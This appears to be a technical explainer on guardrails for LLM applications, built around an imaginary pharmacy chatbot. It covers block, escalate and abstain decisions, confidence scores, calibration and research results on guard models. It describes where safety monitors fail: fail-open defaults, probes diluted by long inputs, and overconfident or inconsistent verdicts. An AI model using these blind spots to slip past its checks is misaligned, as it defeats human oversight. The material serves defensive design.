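# Guardrails for LLM applications: confidence, routing, abstention and the main open-source tools

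## What a guardrail checks and what it can decide

A guardrail is a check outside a large language model (LLM) that inspects the model's input, output or proposed action and decides what happens next. Some guardrails are a few lines of code that search for phone numbers. Others are guard models, trained to classify text or images as safe or unsafe. Developers can write their own checks or start from open-source tools such as NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, Llama Guard and LangKit. These checks handle clear cases with little difficulty, but the options for an uncertain case depend on which decisions the system's builders have provided for.

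An imaginary pharmacy chain has a chat assistant that receives 100,000 messages a day. Customers ask about opening hours, doses and side effects. The assistant can search the chain's medicine leaflets and call software functions, known as tools, that look up a prescription or change or cancel an order. An outside supplier provides the assistant's language model.

### Why the model's own training is not enough

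The supplier has already trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but the pharmacy still has reasons to add checks. The most obvious is that it cannot change the model. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) points out that retraining is expensive and closed models do not allow it, whereas a filter on inputs and outputs needs no access to the model's internals. Requirements also differ between countries and companies. The supplier is unlikely to have trained the model to follow the pharmacy's own rules, such as "Never discuss a prescription before the customer has logged in."

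Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) argue in *CareGuardAI*, a design for a medical assistant that patients use directly, that safety training reduces harmful answers overall but works poorly when safety depends on who is asking. Their example is a woman six months pregnant who asks whether she can take aspirin. An answer that would be harmless as general education can amount to a treatment recommendation for her.

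*AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a checker for the actions of AI agents, says that an external check catches mistakes that a safety-trained model still makes. The check helps only to the extent that it and the model fail on different cases, and a guard model also has weaknesses. According to the paper, Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes every file on a computer depends on the surrounding text rather than on the command being irreversible.

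### One message through the pharmacy assistant

A customer writes: "I'm six months pregnant. Can I take aspirin for a headache, and can you add some to my order?"

A check on the user's input can mask a phone number or stop a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its rules. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library divides input checks into a preflight stage, which runs before the model call, and an input stage, which runs in parallel with it. Running in parallel saves time, but the model may have done costly work before the check blocks the input. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its software for building agents, recommends waiting for the check when starting the model right away would be too expensive or risky.

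The assistant then searches the leaflets and passes what it finds to the model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the NeMo Guardrails documentation, lists "retrieval rails" that filter the retrieved passages at this point. (A rail is that tool's name for one guardrail in a configured sequence.) *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a working example. The software turns the question and each retrieved passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes their cosine similarity, which is higher the closer the texts are in meaning. If the average similarity is below 0.3, the system rejects the question. After the model writes an answer, the software compares it with the passages, this time with a limit of 0.5.

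Such a check works well against a question about football. It would probably do little for the aspirin message, because a general leaflet on aspirin for adults would score well, and so would an answer that left out the leaflet's warning about pregnancy.

Next the model proposes a tool call that adds a pack of aspirin to the order. OpenAI lets developers attach guardrails that run before and after every call to a tool. A guardrail that runs before the call can reject it with a message or stop the whole run. A check at this point can examine the specific product, quantity and customer record. Finally the answer passes an output check, which can filter, edit or block it. NVIDIA also lists dialog rails, which apply across the turns of a conversation and would matter if the customer had mentioned her pregnancy three messages earlier.

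Guardrails that check only the first input and the final output can miss what happens in between. In OpenAI's agent software, one model can hand work to another, and OpenAI warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If an agent in between places the aspirin order, neither kind checks it. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

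### Six decisions

Dong and colleagues define a guardrail as an algorithm that determines "if and how" to act on content to reduce its risks. This definition allows several decisions about how to act.

| Decision | What happens | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The content goes on unchanged | A question about opening hours reaches the model |
| Block | The content goes no further | A request for a forged prescription gets a fixed refusal |
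| Rewrite | Software changes the content and passes it on | A phone number disappears from the message |
| Retry | The model tries again, usually with a note on the fault | An order lacked a quantity, so the model proposes a new one |
| Escalate | A stronger check, a stronger model or a person takes the case | A pharmacist reads the aspirin question |
| Abstain | The system declines to decide or answer because its confidence is too low | The assistant says that it cannot answer reliably |

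Existing software covers the first four well. Guardrails AI calls a single check a validator and lets the developer choose what happens when one fails. The program can prompt the model again, substitute a corrected value, drop the faulty field, return nothing, raise an error, or log the failure and let the text through. Returning nothing looks like abstention to the customer, but a failed check triggers it, not low confidence.

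*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a check on tool calls that can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. After feedback, the agent revises its plan and tries again. If the agent uses up its retries, the check blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. This is a form of escalation, but it is triggered by the number of failed attempts. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes a check that reports its findings on an answer and leaves the application to act on them. The application can then rewrite the answer or ask the user a clarifying question. For the aspirin message, asking whether a doctor has recommended aspirin might be enough to decide how to respond.

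A yes-or-no check cannot express escalation or abstention. It has two outputs, and the pharmacy can attach one action to each. If "unsafe" leads to a block, the aspirin question meets the same refusal as the request for a forged prescription. If "unsafe" sends the message to a pharmacist, she has to read the forgery requests as well. Separating "this is forbidden" from "there is too little here to decide" takes a third output or a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely a decision is to be correct. (Whether such a number deserves trust is a matter of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.)

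The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical guard model, defines a response as safe only if the available information supports that verdict. Every other response is unsafe, including cases where missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern open. The model also writes out its reason, so a human reader can tell a violation from an open question, but a program that acts on the label alone cannot. Guardrails in OpenAI's agent software also return a yes-or-no result, known as a tripwire. Pausing for human approval is a separate mechanism, which the developer attaches to a tool.

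*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) builds the third output into the guard model. For each action that an agent proposes, the model assigns probabilities to "execute", "ask" and "refuse". If "refuse" has the highest probability, the system blocks the action. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "execute" by the sum of "execute" and "ask", then executes the action if the result reaches a chosen threshold and asks the user first if it doesn't. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is about 0.67, so the system executes the action at a threshold of 0.5 but asks the user at a threshold of 0.8. A hospital and a note-taking app could use the same model with different thresholds.

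Models given the third option do not always use it. Without special training for the task, small open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters executed more than 56% of the actions they should have asked about. Two LLMs wrote the reference labels and the researchers settled disagreements, so the line between "execute" and "ask" is partly a convention that these models had no chance to learn.

### Breaking a policy and getting an answer wrong

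Whether an answer breaks a policy is a separate question from whether it is correct. Suppose an assistant recommends ten times the proper dose of a painkiller, in a reply that contains no abuse, private data or request for anything illegal. A policy check that looks only for those things will pass the reply with justifiably high confidence.

Errors of this kind can be the most common where the stakes are high. *MAM-AI* (2026) reports on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant's dangerous answers were mostly doses wrong by a factor of about ten, drugs that the patient's condition ruled out, and unsafe management of the case. An AI model made those judgements and clinicians have not yet reviewed them, so the pattern is more useful than the exact counts.

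An answer can also be correct but unsafe, or cautious but wrong, so Nasarian and colleagues score each draft separately for clinical safety and for hallucination (fluent statements without support). Their system releases a draft only if both risk scores are low enough, and otherwise revises or blocks it. In the aspirin example, an ordinary model replied that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin in certain pregnancies and told the woman to consult her own provider. The researchers rated this as high risk because it named a treatment without knowing her history. Some clinicians might find the reply reasonable, but they would be disagreeing with the researchers about policy, since both sides could accept every fact in it.

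In *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026), clinicians labeled health claims from TikTok videos about pregnancy for accuracy and harm. The advice to eat vegetables to make a baby smarter was inaccurate but harmless. Only four search queries were among both the ten that produced the most inaccurate claims and the ten that produced the most harmful ones.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* shows that a general policy check does little to establish correctness. Its prescription tests keep the patient's consultation fixed and change only the proposed drug, so one version is safe and the other is not. On drug interactions and contraindications (conditions that rule a drug out), the general guard models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored between 49.7 and 50.0 out of 100, which is about chance. Claude Fable 5, a much stronger general model, scored 95.9 on medical safety cases adapted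 from another benchmark, but 57.2 on interactions and 66.7 on contraindications. Physicians agreed with 98.6% of a random sample of the benchmark's safety labels, so bad labels are an unlikely explanation for the low scores, though the sample was not limited to prescriptions.

Researchers made this distinction only loosely when they first sorted the tools in 2024. Dong and colleagues treated accuracy as something to measure in the main model, not as a guardrail's job, yet they listed hallucination among the things a guardrail might have to prevent. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a longer survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues, compared six tools on a checklist of eight properties. It ticked hallucination for all six tools, uncertainty for three and robustness for none. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (Ayyamperumal and Ge, 2024) sorted protections by whether they act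 around the model, in the documents it retrieves or in its parameters. *SoK* (2025) went beyond such lists and tested guardrails against jailbreaks for security, efficiency and utility.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that 1,000 of the pharmacy's 100,000 daily messages are harmful. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable content that a check flags. At a rate of 1%, the check flags 990 of the 99,000 acceptable messages. The miss rate is the share of harmful content that the check fails to flag. At a rate of 10%, the check misses 100 harmful messages and flags the other 900. More than half of the 1,890 flagged messages are therefore acceptable.

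Many false alarms come from a word or two. Balloli and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation model classified the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the users' questions but 4.2% of the answers, mostly as "specialized advice", a category that could cover almost any medical answer. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports similar false alarms on harmless prompts containing phrases such as "burn it down". It also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to doubtful labels in the test data, so a published error rate partly reflects the labellers' judgement.

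A threshold is the score at which the system's action changes. If a message scores 0.62 for abuse, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A better check can reduce both, but not always to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite string. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. The proof does not estimate how often errors occur in practice, and a guard can still perfectly enforce simple policies, such as a ban on a fixed list of words.

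Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without abstaining or escalating. If 3,000 of the day's messages go to pharmacists, coverage is 97%. The system can also make mistakes in choosing which cases to hand over. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, used as a guard, asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should simply have executed, but executed more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

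When a check stops working, a system that lets the content through is said to fail open, and one that blocks it is said to fail closed. OpenAI's guardrails library fails open by default. If a check cannot run, the library reports that the tripwire did not trigger, the same result as for a clean message. A strict mode raises an error instead. Under the default, a ten-minute outage would let about 700 of the pharmacy's messages through unchecked if they arrived evenly through the day. For sensitive actions in cybersecurity work, OpenAI's guide to human review advises failing closed when a reviewer is unavailable or takes too long. The pharmacy could reasonably let the check that keeps conversations on topic fail open and have the check that guards orders fail closed.

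## How a system estimates its confidence

A confidence score can come from five places: the probability the model gave to its verdict, a figure the model states in words, the agreement among repeated answers, a small predictor that reads the model's internal activity, or a separate model that judges the finished answer. In the pharmacy, the score may apply to a guard model's verdict ("this message is unsafe") or the assistant's answer ("leave six hours between tablets"). The available signals differ between the two because the pharmacy can run an open guard model on its own servers, while the supplier hosts the assistant's model.

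Researchers often grade confidence scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### The probability of the verdict token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Llama Guard gives its verdict as "safe" or "unsafe", so software can look up the logits of those two words at the point where the verdict appears. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual formula, which normalizes over the two words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

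$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Suppose a message gets a logit of 3.0 for "unsafe" and 1.6 for "safe". Since e^3.0 is about 20.1 and e^1.6 is about 5.0, the probability of "unsafe" is 20.1 divided by 25.1, or 0.80. The calculation also works from probabilities. If "unsafe" has 60%, "safe" has 15% and other words have the remaining 25%, the probability of "unsafe" between the two labels is 0.60 divided by 0.75, which is again 0.80.

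Normalizing hides how much probability went to other words. Shares of 4% and 1% would also give 0.80, even though the model would most likely write something else. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. One model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 replies.

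The score takes almost no extra computation, because the guard has already computed the logits. Its main weakness is overconfidence. When Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, which makes it hard to tell doubtful cases from clear ones. Newer guards are also overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in its comparison, had a high rate of errors made with over 90% confidence. Guard models' safety scores also shift between paraphrases of the same response, and smaller models are the least consistent, according to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025).

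A model that always gives the same answer can still produce a useful confidence score. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, although the correct answer to half of them was NO. Yet the difference between its YES and NO logits separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Valid conclusions generally scored higher, but all the scores were on the YES side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

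An answer in free text has no verdict token. One common substitute is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. A threshold chosen under one prompt can therefore be badly wrong under another.

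### Confidence tokens

Another way to score free text is to train the model to add a verdict on its own answer. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2025, first released in 2024), Chuang, Sarma and colleagues had a model answer training questions, added a "confident" token to each correct answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They kept the model from learning the text of the wrong answers, so that it would learn to mark mistakes without learning to repeat them. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens, the same calculation as for "safe" and "unsafe".

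The researchers tested the score by sending low-confidence questions from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, sending 39% of the questions was enough to match the large model's accuracy. On three other datasets it took between 40% and 65%. The best competing score, the probability a fine-tuned model assigned to the answer, required sending 90% on MMLU. The small model still gave high confidence to a wrong answer about processor design and low confidence to a correct one about the English Reformation. The training carried over only partly to new questions, since a model trained on a different question set had to send about 70% of the MMLU questions.

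Confidence tokens require access to the model's weights, which the pharmacy doesn't have. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) later applied the same idea without that access, by fine-tuning separate models to label another system's verdict correct or incorrect and taking the score from that pair of tokens.

### A confidence stated in words

It is simpler to ask the model how confident it is. Kim and Kang asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Asking adds only a few tokens or one more short call, and it works with any model that returns text.

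A model's stated confidence partly reflects its internal activity. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that internal activity just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained.

The figure's usefulness in practice is much less certain. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The questions were hard for at least some of the models (Gemma-3-4B got 16% right), but a useful confidence figure should have been lower on hard questions. Some replies contained no confidence figure that the software could read, so a guardrail needs a rule for that case.

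Kim and Kang tested something closer to what a guardrail does. They gave each model an answer and had it write only the probability that the answer was correct. On average, the models rated the reference answer only 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer from another model. They rated it lower in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 11 points. These were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. A pharmacy that wanted to check leaflet-based answers this way would have to test the method on its own answers first.

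### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it will often give a different answer when asked again. But correct answers also vary in wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so a measure that compares the exact text would overstate the uncertainty.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the spread of meanings instead. Their program samples ten answers to the same question. A second language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes

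$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$. A simpler "discrete" version just counts answers. Suppose a customer asks how long to leave between tablets, and seven of the ten answers say six hours, two say four and one says eight. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if no two did.

Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy computed from the exact text averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true, then using the probability of that verdict, averaged 0.698. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one.

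The grouping can go wrong, as it did for a question about when a television service began. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the entailment check put them in separate groups and the program reported uncertainty where there was none. Long answers need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. The researchers broke each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

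A more serious weakness is that the method can't detect an error the model makes every time. If the assistant has learned a dose that is ten times too high, all ten samples will give that dose and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

The performance of semantic entropy also varies between set-ups. In *BEACON* (2026), which combines many signals to detect hallucinations, it was the strongest single signal but had an AUROC of only 0.595. Some of the difference may be because *BEACON* used a small specialized model to judge entailment, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5.

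The method takes a lot of compute because it needs ten extra answers per question, plus the entailment checks. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, so ten answers need 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if none do.

### A predictor trained on internal activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of each token's activations at a middle layer, averages these sums over the prompt and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Because the probes reuse activations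 the main model has already computed, they need less than one ten-thousandth of the compute required for a language model to classify the prompt.

Averaging works poorly on long inputs because a harmful request of 20 tokens inside a document of 20,000 contributes only a thousandth of the average. Training on long documents would help, but it raised training costs more than tenfold, so the researchers instead designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. These did better on long prompts, and the best were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a classification prompt. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), however, states that probes used alone are known to perform worse than classifiers based on language models. Developers often use a probe to screen all the traffic and a language model to check the uncertain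 cases.

Probes can also predict whether an answer is correct, but many learn shortcuts. If correct answers in the training data tend to be short, the probe may learn to measure length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word is right. The data is balanced so that the answer alone gives no clue, and the probe must combine the added word with whatever the model has encoded about correctness. The training used only trivia questions. For the model Gemma-2-2b, a conventional probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on trivia to 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The new probe beat the conventional one in five of six tests on unfamiliar question sets. Still, an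 AUROC of 0.65 is a weak basis for deciding which answers a pharmacist should read.

It is also unclear how much a probe adds when token probabilities are available. Villuri and colleagues found that, on their logic questions, a probe improved AUROC over the YES and NO logits by 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model but by only 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Long reasoning can also weaken probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), when GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason at length, a linear probe predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.64 on one test. A small neural network recovered part of the loss, reaching 0.76, but did worse than the linear probe on a related task.

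### A separate model that judges the result

The remaining option is to leave the original model as it is and have another model assess its output. CorrectGuard applies this to guardrails. Faulkner and colleagues consider a company that buys a guardrail as a service and sees only its verdicts. Privacy rules stop staff from reading customers' messages, so nobody can label the verdicts as right or wrong. Instead, an automated evaluator reads each message with its verdict and estimates whether the verdict is correct.

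The researchers used 13 public datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), attempts to extract information, and harmless messages. They ran three open guard models on every dataset, treated each model as a closed service and recorded whether each verdict was right. They then prepared an evaluator on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 13. The table shows average accuracy over the 13 rounds. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of trusting every verdict, which is the guard's own accuracy, so an evaluator is useful only if it beats that column.

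| Guard model | Trust every verdict | GPT-5.4 with ten examples (best version) | Fine-tuned Phi-4 | Fingerprint only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 72% |

The last column covers companies where even software is not allowed to read the message. A program removes personal details, turns the text into an embedding, keeps only the sign of each number and adds noise. The evaluator receives the resulting fingerprint instead of the message, and it retains little useful information.

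GPT-5.4's gains are large, but an evaluator that reads the message can classify it independently and compare the result with the guard's verdict. Part of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better classifier than a guard with 2 billion parameters. In that case, the pharmacy might do just as well using GPT-5.4 as the guard, if it could afford to.

The evaluators that produced a numerical score were better at ranking verdicts than at estimating how often those verdicts were right. Even in the best pairing, confidence and accuracy differed by about 21 points on average. Using the ranking, a system could keep the most trustworthy 37.5% to 52% of verdicts, depending on the guard, but 15% of those would be wrong. It would have to send the remaining 48% to 62.5% of its traffic elsewhere.

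### When the provider hides token probabilities

Some providers return only text, without the token probabilities needed to compute the verdict-token and confidence-token scores. Faulkner and colleagues could not get these probabilities from GPT-5.4, so their most accurate evaluator returned only "correct" or "incorrect", with no score for ranking cases. Probes need the model's activations, which closed services don't normally share either.

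When token probabilities are unavailable, a system can still use stated confidence or the discrete form of semantic entropy, which measures agreement among samples. Farquhar and colleagues developed the discrete form because GPT-4 did not expose probabilities at the time. Stated confidence may be the better of the two for moderation verdicts, since *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that it ranked errors better than agreement among samples did, though token probabilities ranked them best. The system can also use a separate evaluator, which can supply a graded score if the company runs it on its own machines.

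The pharmacy could also feed the assistant's finished answers to an open model and read that model's token probabilities. Kim and Kang warn that a model gives an answer from elsewhere a lower score than one it produced itself in the same context, so a threshold set on the open model's own answers would flag too many of the assistant's. Sampling ten extra answers for each of the 100,000 daily messages would add a million model calls a day, so the pharmacy would probably reserve sampling for questions about medicines.

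## Whether the confidence scores can be trusted

Confidence scores can help the pharmacy in two ways. If they are calibrated, so that about 95% of the verdicts scoring 0.95 are correct, staff can estimate the error rate from the score and choose a threshold accordingly. If wrong verdicts tend to score lower than right ones, pharmacists can catch many of the mistakes by checking only the lowest scores. Scores can have one of these properties without the other, and the usual fix for poor calibration doesn't help pharmacists find the mistakes.

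### Expected calibration error

Measuring calibration takes a set of cases with known correct answers. Software sorts the cases into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

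$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $|B_m|$ is the number in group $m$, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose the pharmacy has 100 labeled verdicts. The guard gave 60 of them an average confidence of 0.95, and 80% of those were correct. It gave the other 40 an average confidence of 0.70, and 65% of those were correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

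The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an ECE of 0.11 can mean too much confidence or too little. In this example, the guard is overconfident in both groups. Averaging can also hide a large gap in one group. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap, here 0.15.

ECE can be unreliable on a small sample. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers software that classifies a text's sentiment toward a named target, reports ECEs of 3.0 to 9.8 percentage points on most of its test data. On a set of 15 Bosnian records, ECE was 36.5 points, which the researchers considered too unstable to support a conclusion.

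Guo and colleagues found that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. A network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, and larger networks have more capacity to do so.

### A low ECE with no power to find mistakes

A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer has an ECE near zero, as *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out. But its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because right and wrong answers get the same score. That score would not help a pharmacist choose which answers to check.

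*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) reports a similar case from a test of models that read images, some of them dark or spoiled by glare. One model's stated confidence had a low ECE, 0.011, but an AUROC of only 0.56. A signal taken from inside the same model had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers. The paper explains that a confidence score that stays near 0.9 is well calibrated if the model is right 90% of the time, but it can't separate the good answers from the bad.

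Good ranking doesn't guarantee better final decisions either. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* separates ranking from the question of whether the next step, such as sending the selected cases to another model, improves those decisions.

### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Recalibration uses labeled cases to convert a model's raw scores into more accurate probabilities. The model itself stays the same.

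Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$. With two possible verdicts, only the lead of one logit over the other matters. If "unsafe" leads "safe" by $d$, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A lead of 4 gives a probability of 0.98. A temperature of 2 halves the lead, which lowers the probability to 0.88. Temperatures above 1 reduce confidence, and those below 1 increase it.

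To choose the temperature, software minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the labeled cases. NLL is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A correct label given 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes affect the fit heavily. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that there is exactly one best temperature as long as the calibration set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the fit pushes the temperature toward zero and every score toward certainty. A guard that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 cases, so this is a real danger with small sets. A simple precaution is to forbid temperatures below 1. The method also works when a provider returns the probabilities of all the labels but not the logits.

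Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*. It multiplies the lead by *a*, adds *b*, and converts the result into a probability. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, a lead of 4 becomes 1, and the probability is 0.73. A lead of 1.5 becomes −0.25, so the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.44 and the verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe". A guard that flags too many messages may need this shift, which temperature scaling cannot provide. Platt scaling keeps the order of messages from most to least likely unsafe, but the shift moves the point at which the verdict changes, so different messages may become the most doubtful.

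Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores. According to *Probability calibration* in the documentation for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, it does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 cases, but its flexibility makes it more likely to overfit small sets. It also creates ties, because it gives all scores on the same step the same probability.

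### What temperature scaling leaves unchanged

If "unsafe" leads by 4, 2 and 1 on three messages, their confidence is 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73 before scaling, and 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2. Scaling lowers every number but keeps the order, so a pharmacist with time to check one message will get the same one either way.

Scaling can still change how many cases she receives. If the system escalates messages that score below 0.80, it escalates one of the three before scaling and two afterwards. But the pharmacy could have selected the same two by setting a threshold of 0.94 on the raw scores. Calibration therefore doesn't improve the selection, though it makes a score of 0.80 correspond to about 80% accuracy.

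*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) found that recalibration adds little when software already picks the threshold from labeled data. Its system passes cases to a simpler model while keeping the rate of violations under a set limit. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.06, but the share of cases the system could pass on changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. That share depended much more on how well the score ranked the cases.

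Temperature scaling is guaranteed to keep cases in the same order of confidence only when there are two labels. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three labels, where two cases have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3 these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the cases swap places. This could happen in a guard that chooses among "execute", "ask" and "refuse", though according to the paper such swaps probably affect very few cases.

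Recalibration cannot fix scores that are almost all 0 or 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard for text and images that returned only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. A guard that wrote out its reasoning first gave scores of 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When it could flag no more than 1% of acceptable content, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content that it catches. Once a guard has reasoned to a conclusion, that conclusion almost determines the verdict word, so the word's probability may be a poor measure of how doubtful the case was.

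### Safety-Flag: three tests on the same items

Hu built the Safety-Flag benchmark to measure the direction of a moderator's errors, its calibration and its ranking of errors on the same items. The benchmark contains about 1,400 items, with 198 to 200 drawn from each of seven existing benchmarks, and roughly half are harmful. The items include jailbreak attempts, insults without slurs, everyday moral judgments and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each item, the model chooses between (A), flag, and (B), do not flag. The confidence score is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the combined probability of both letters.

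The table shows results for six general-purpose open models. ECE "after" is measured on half of the items after fitting one temperature per model on the other half, and is averaged over 20 random splits. The last two columns give selective risk, the error rate among the cases the system decides itself, first when it decides every case and then when it hands over the less confident half.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE before | ECE after | Risk, full coverage | Risk, 50% coverage |
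|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
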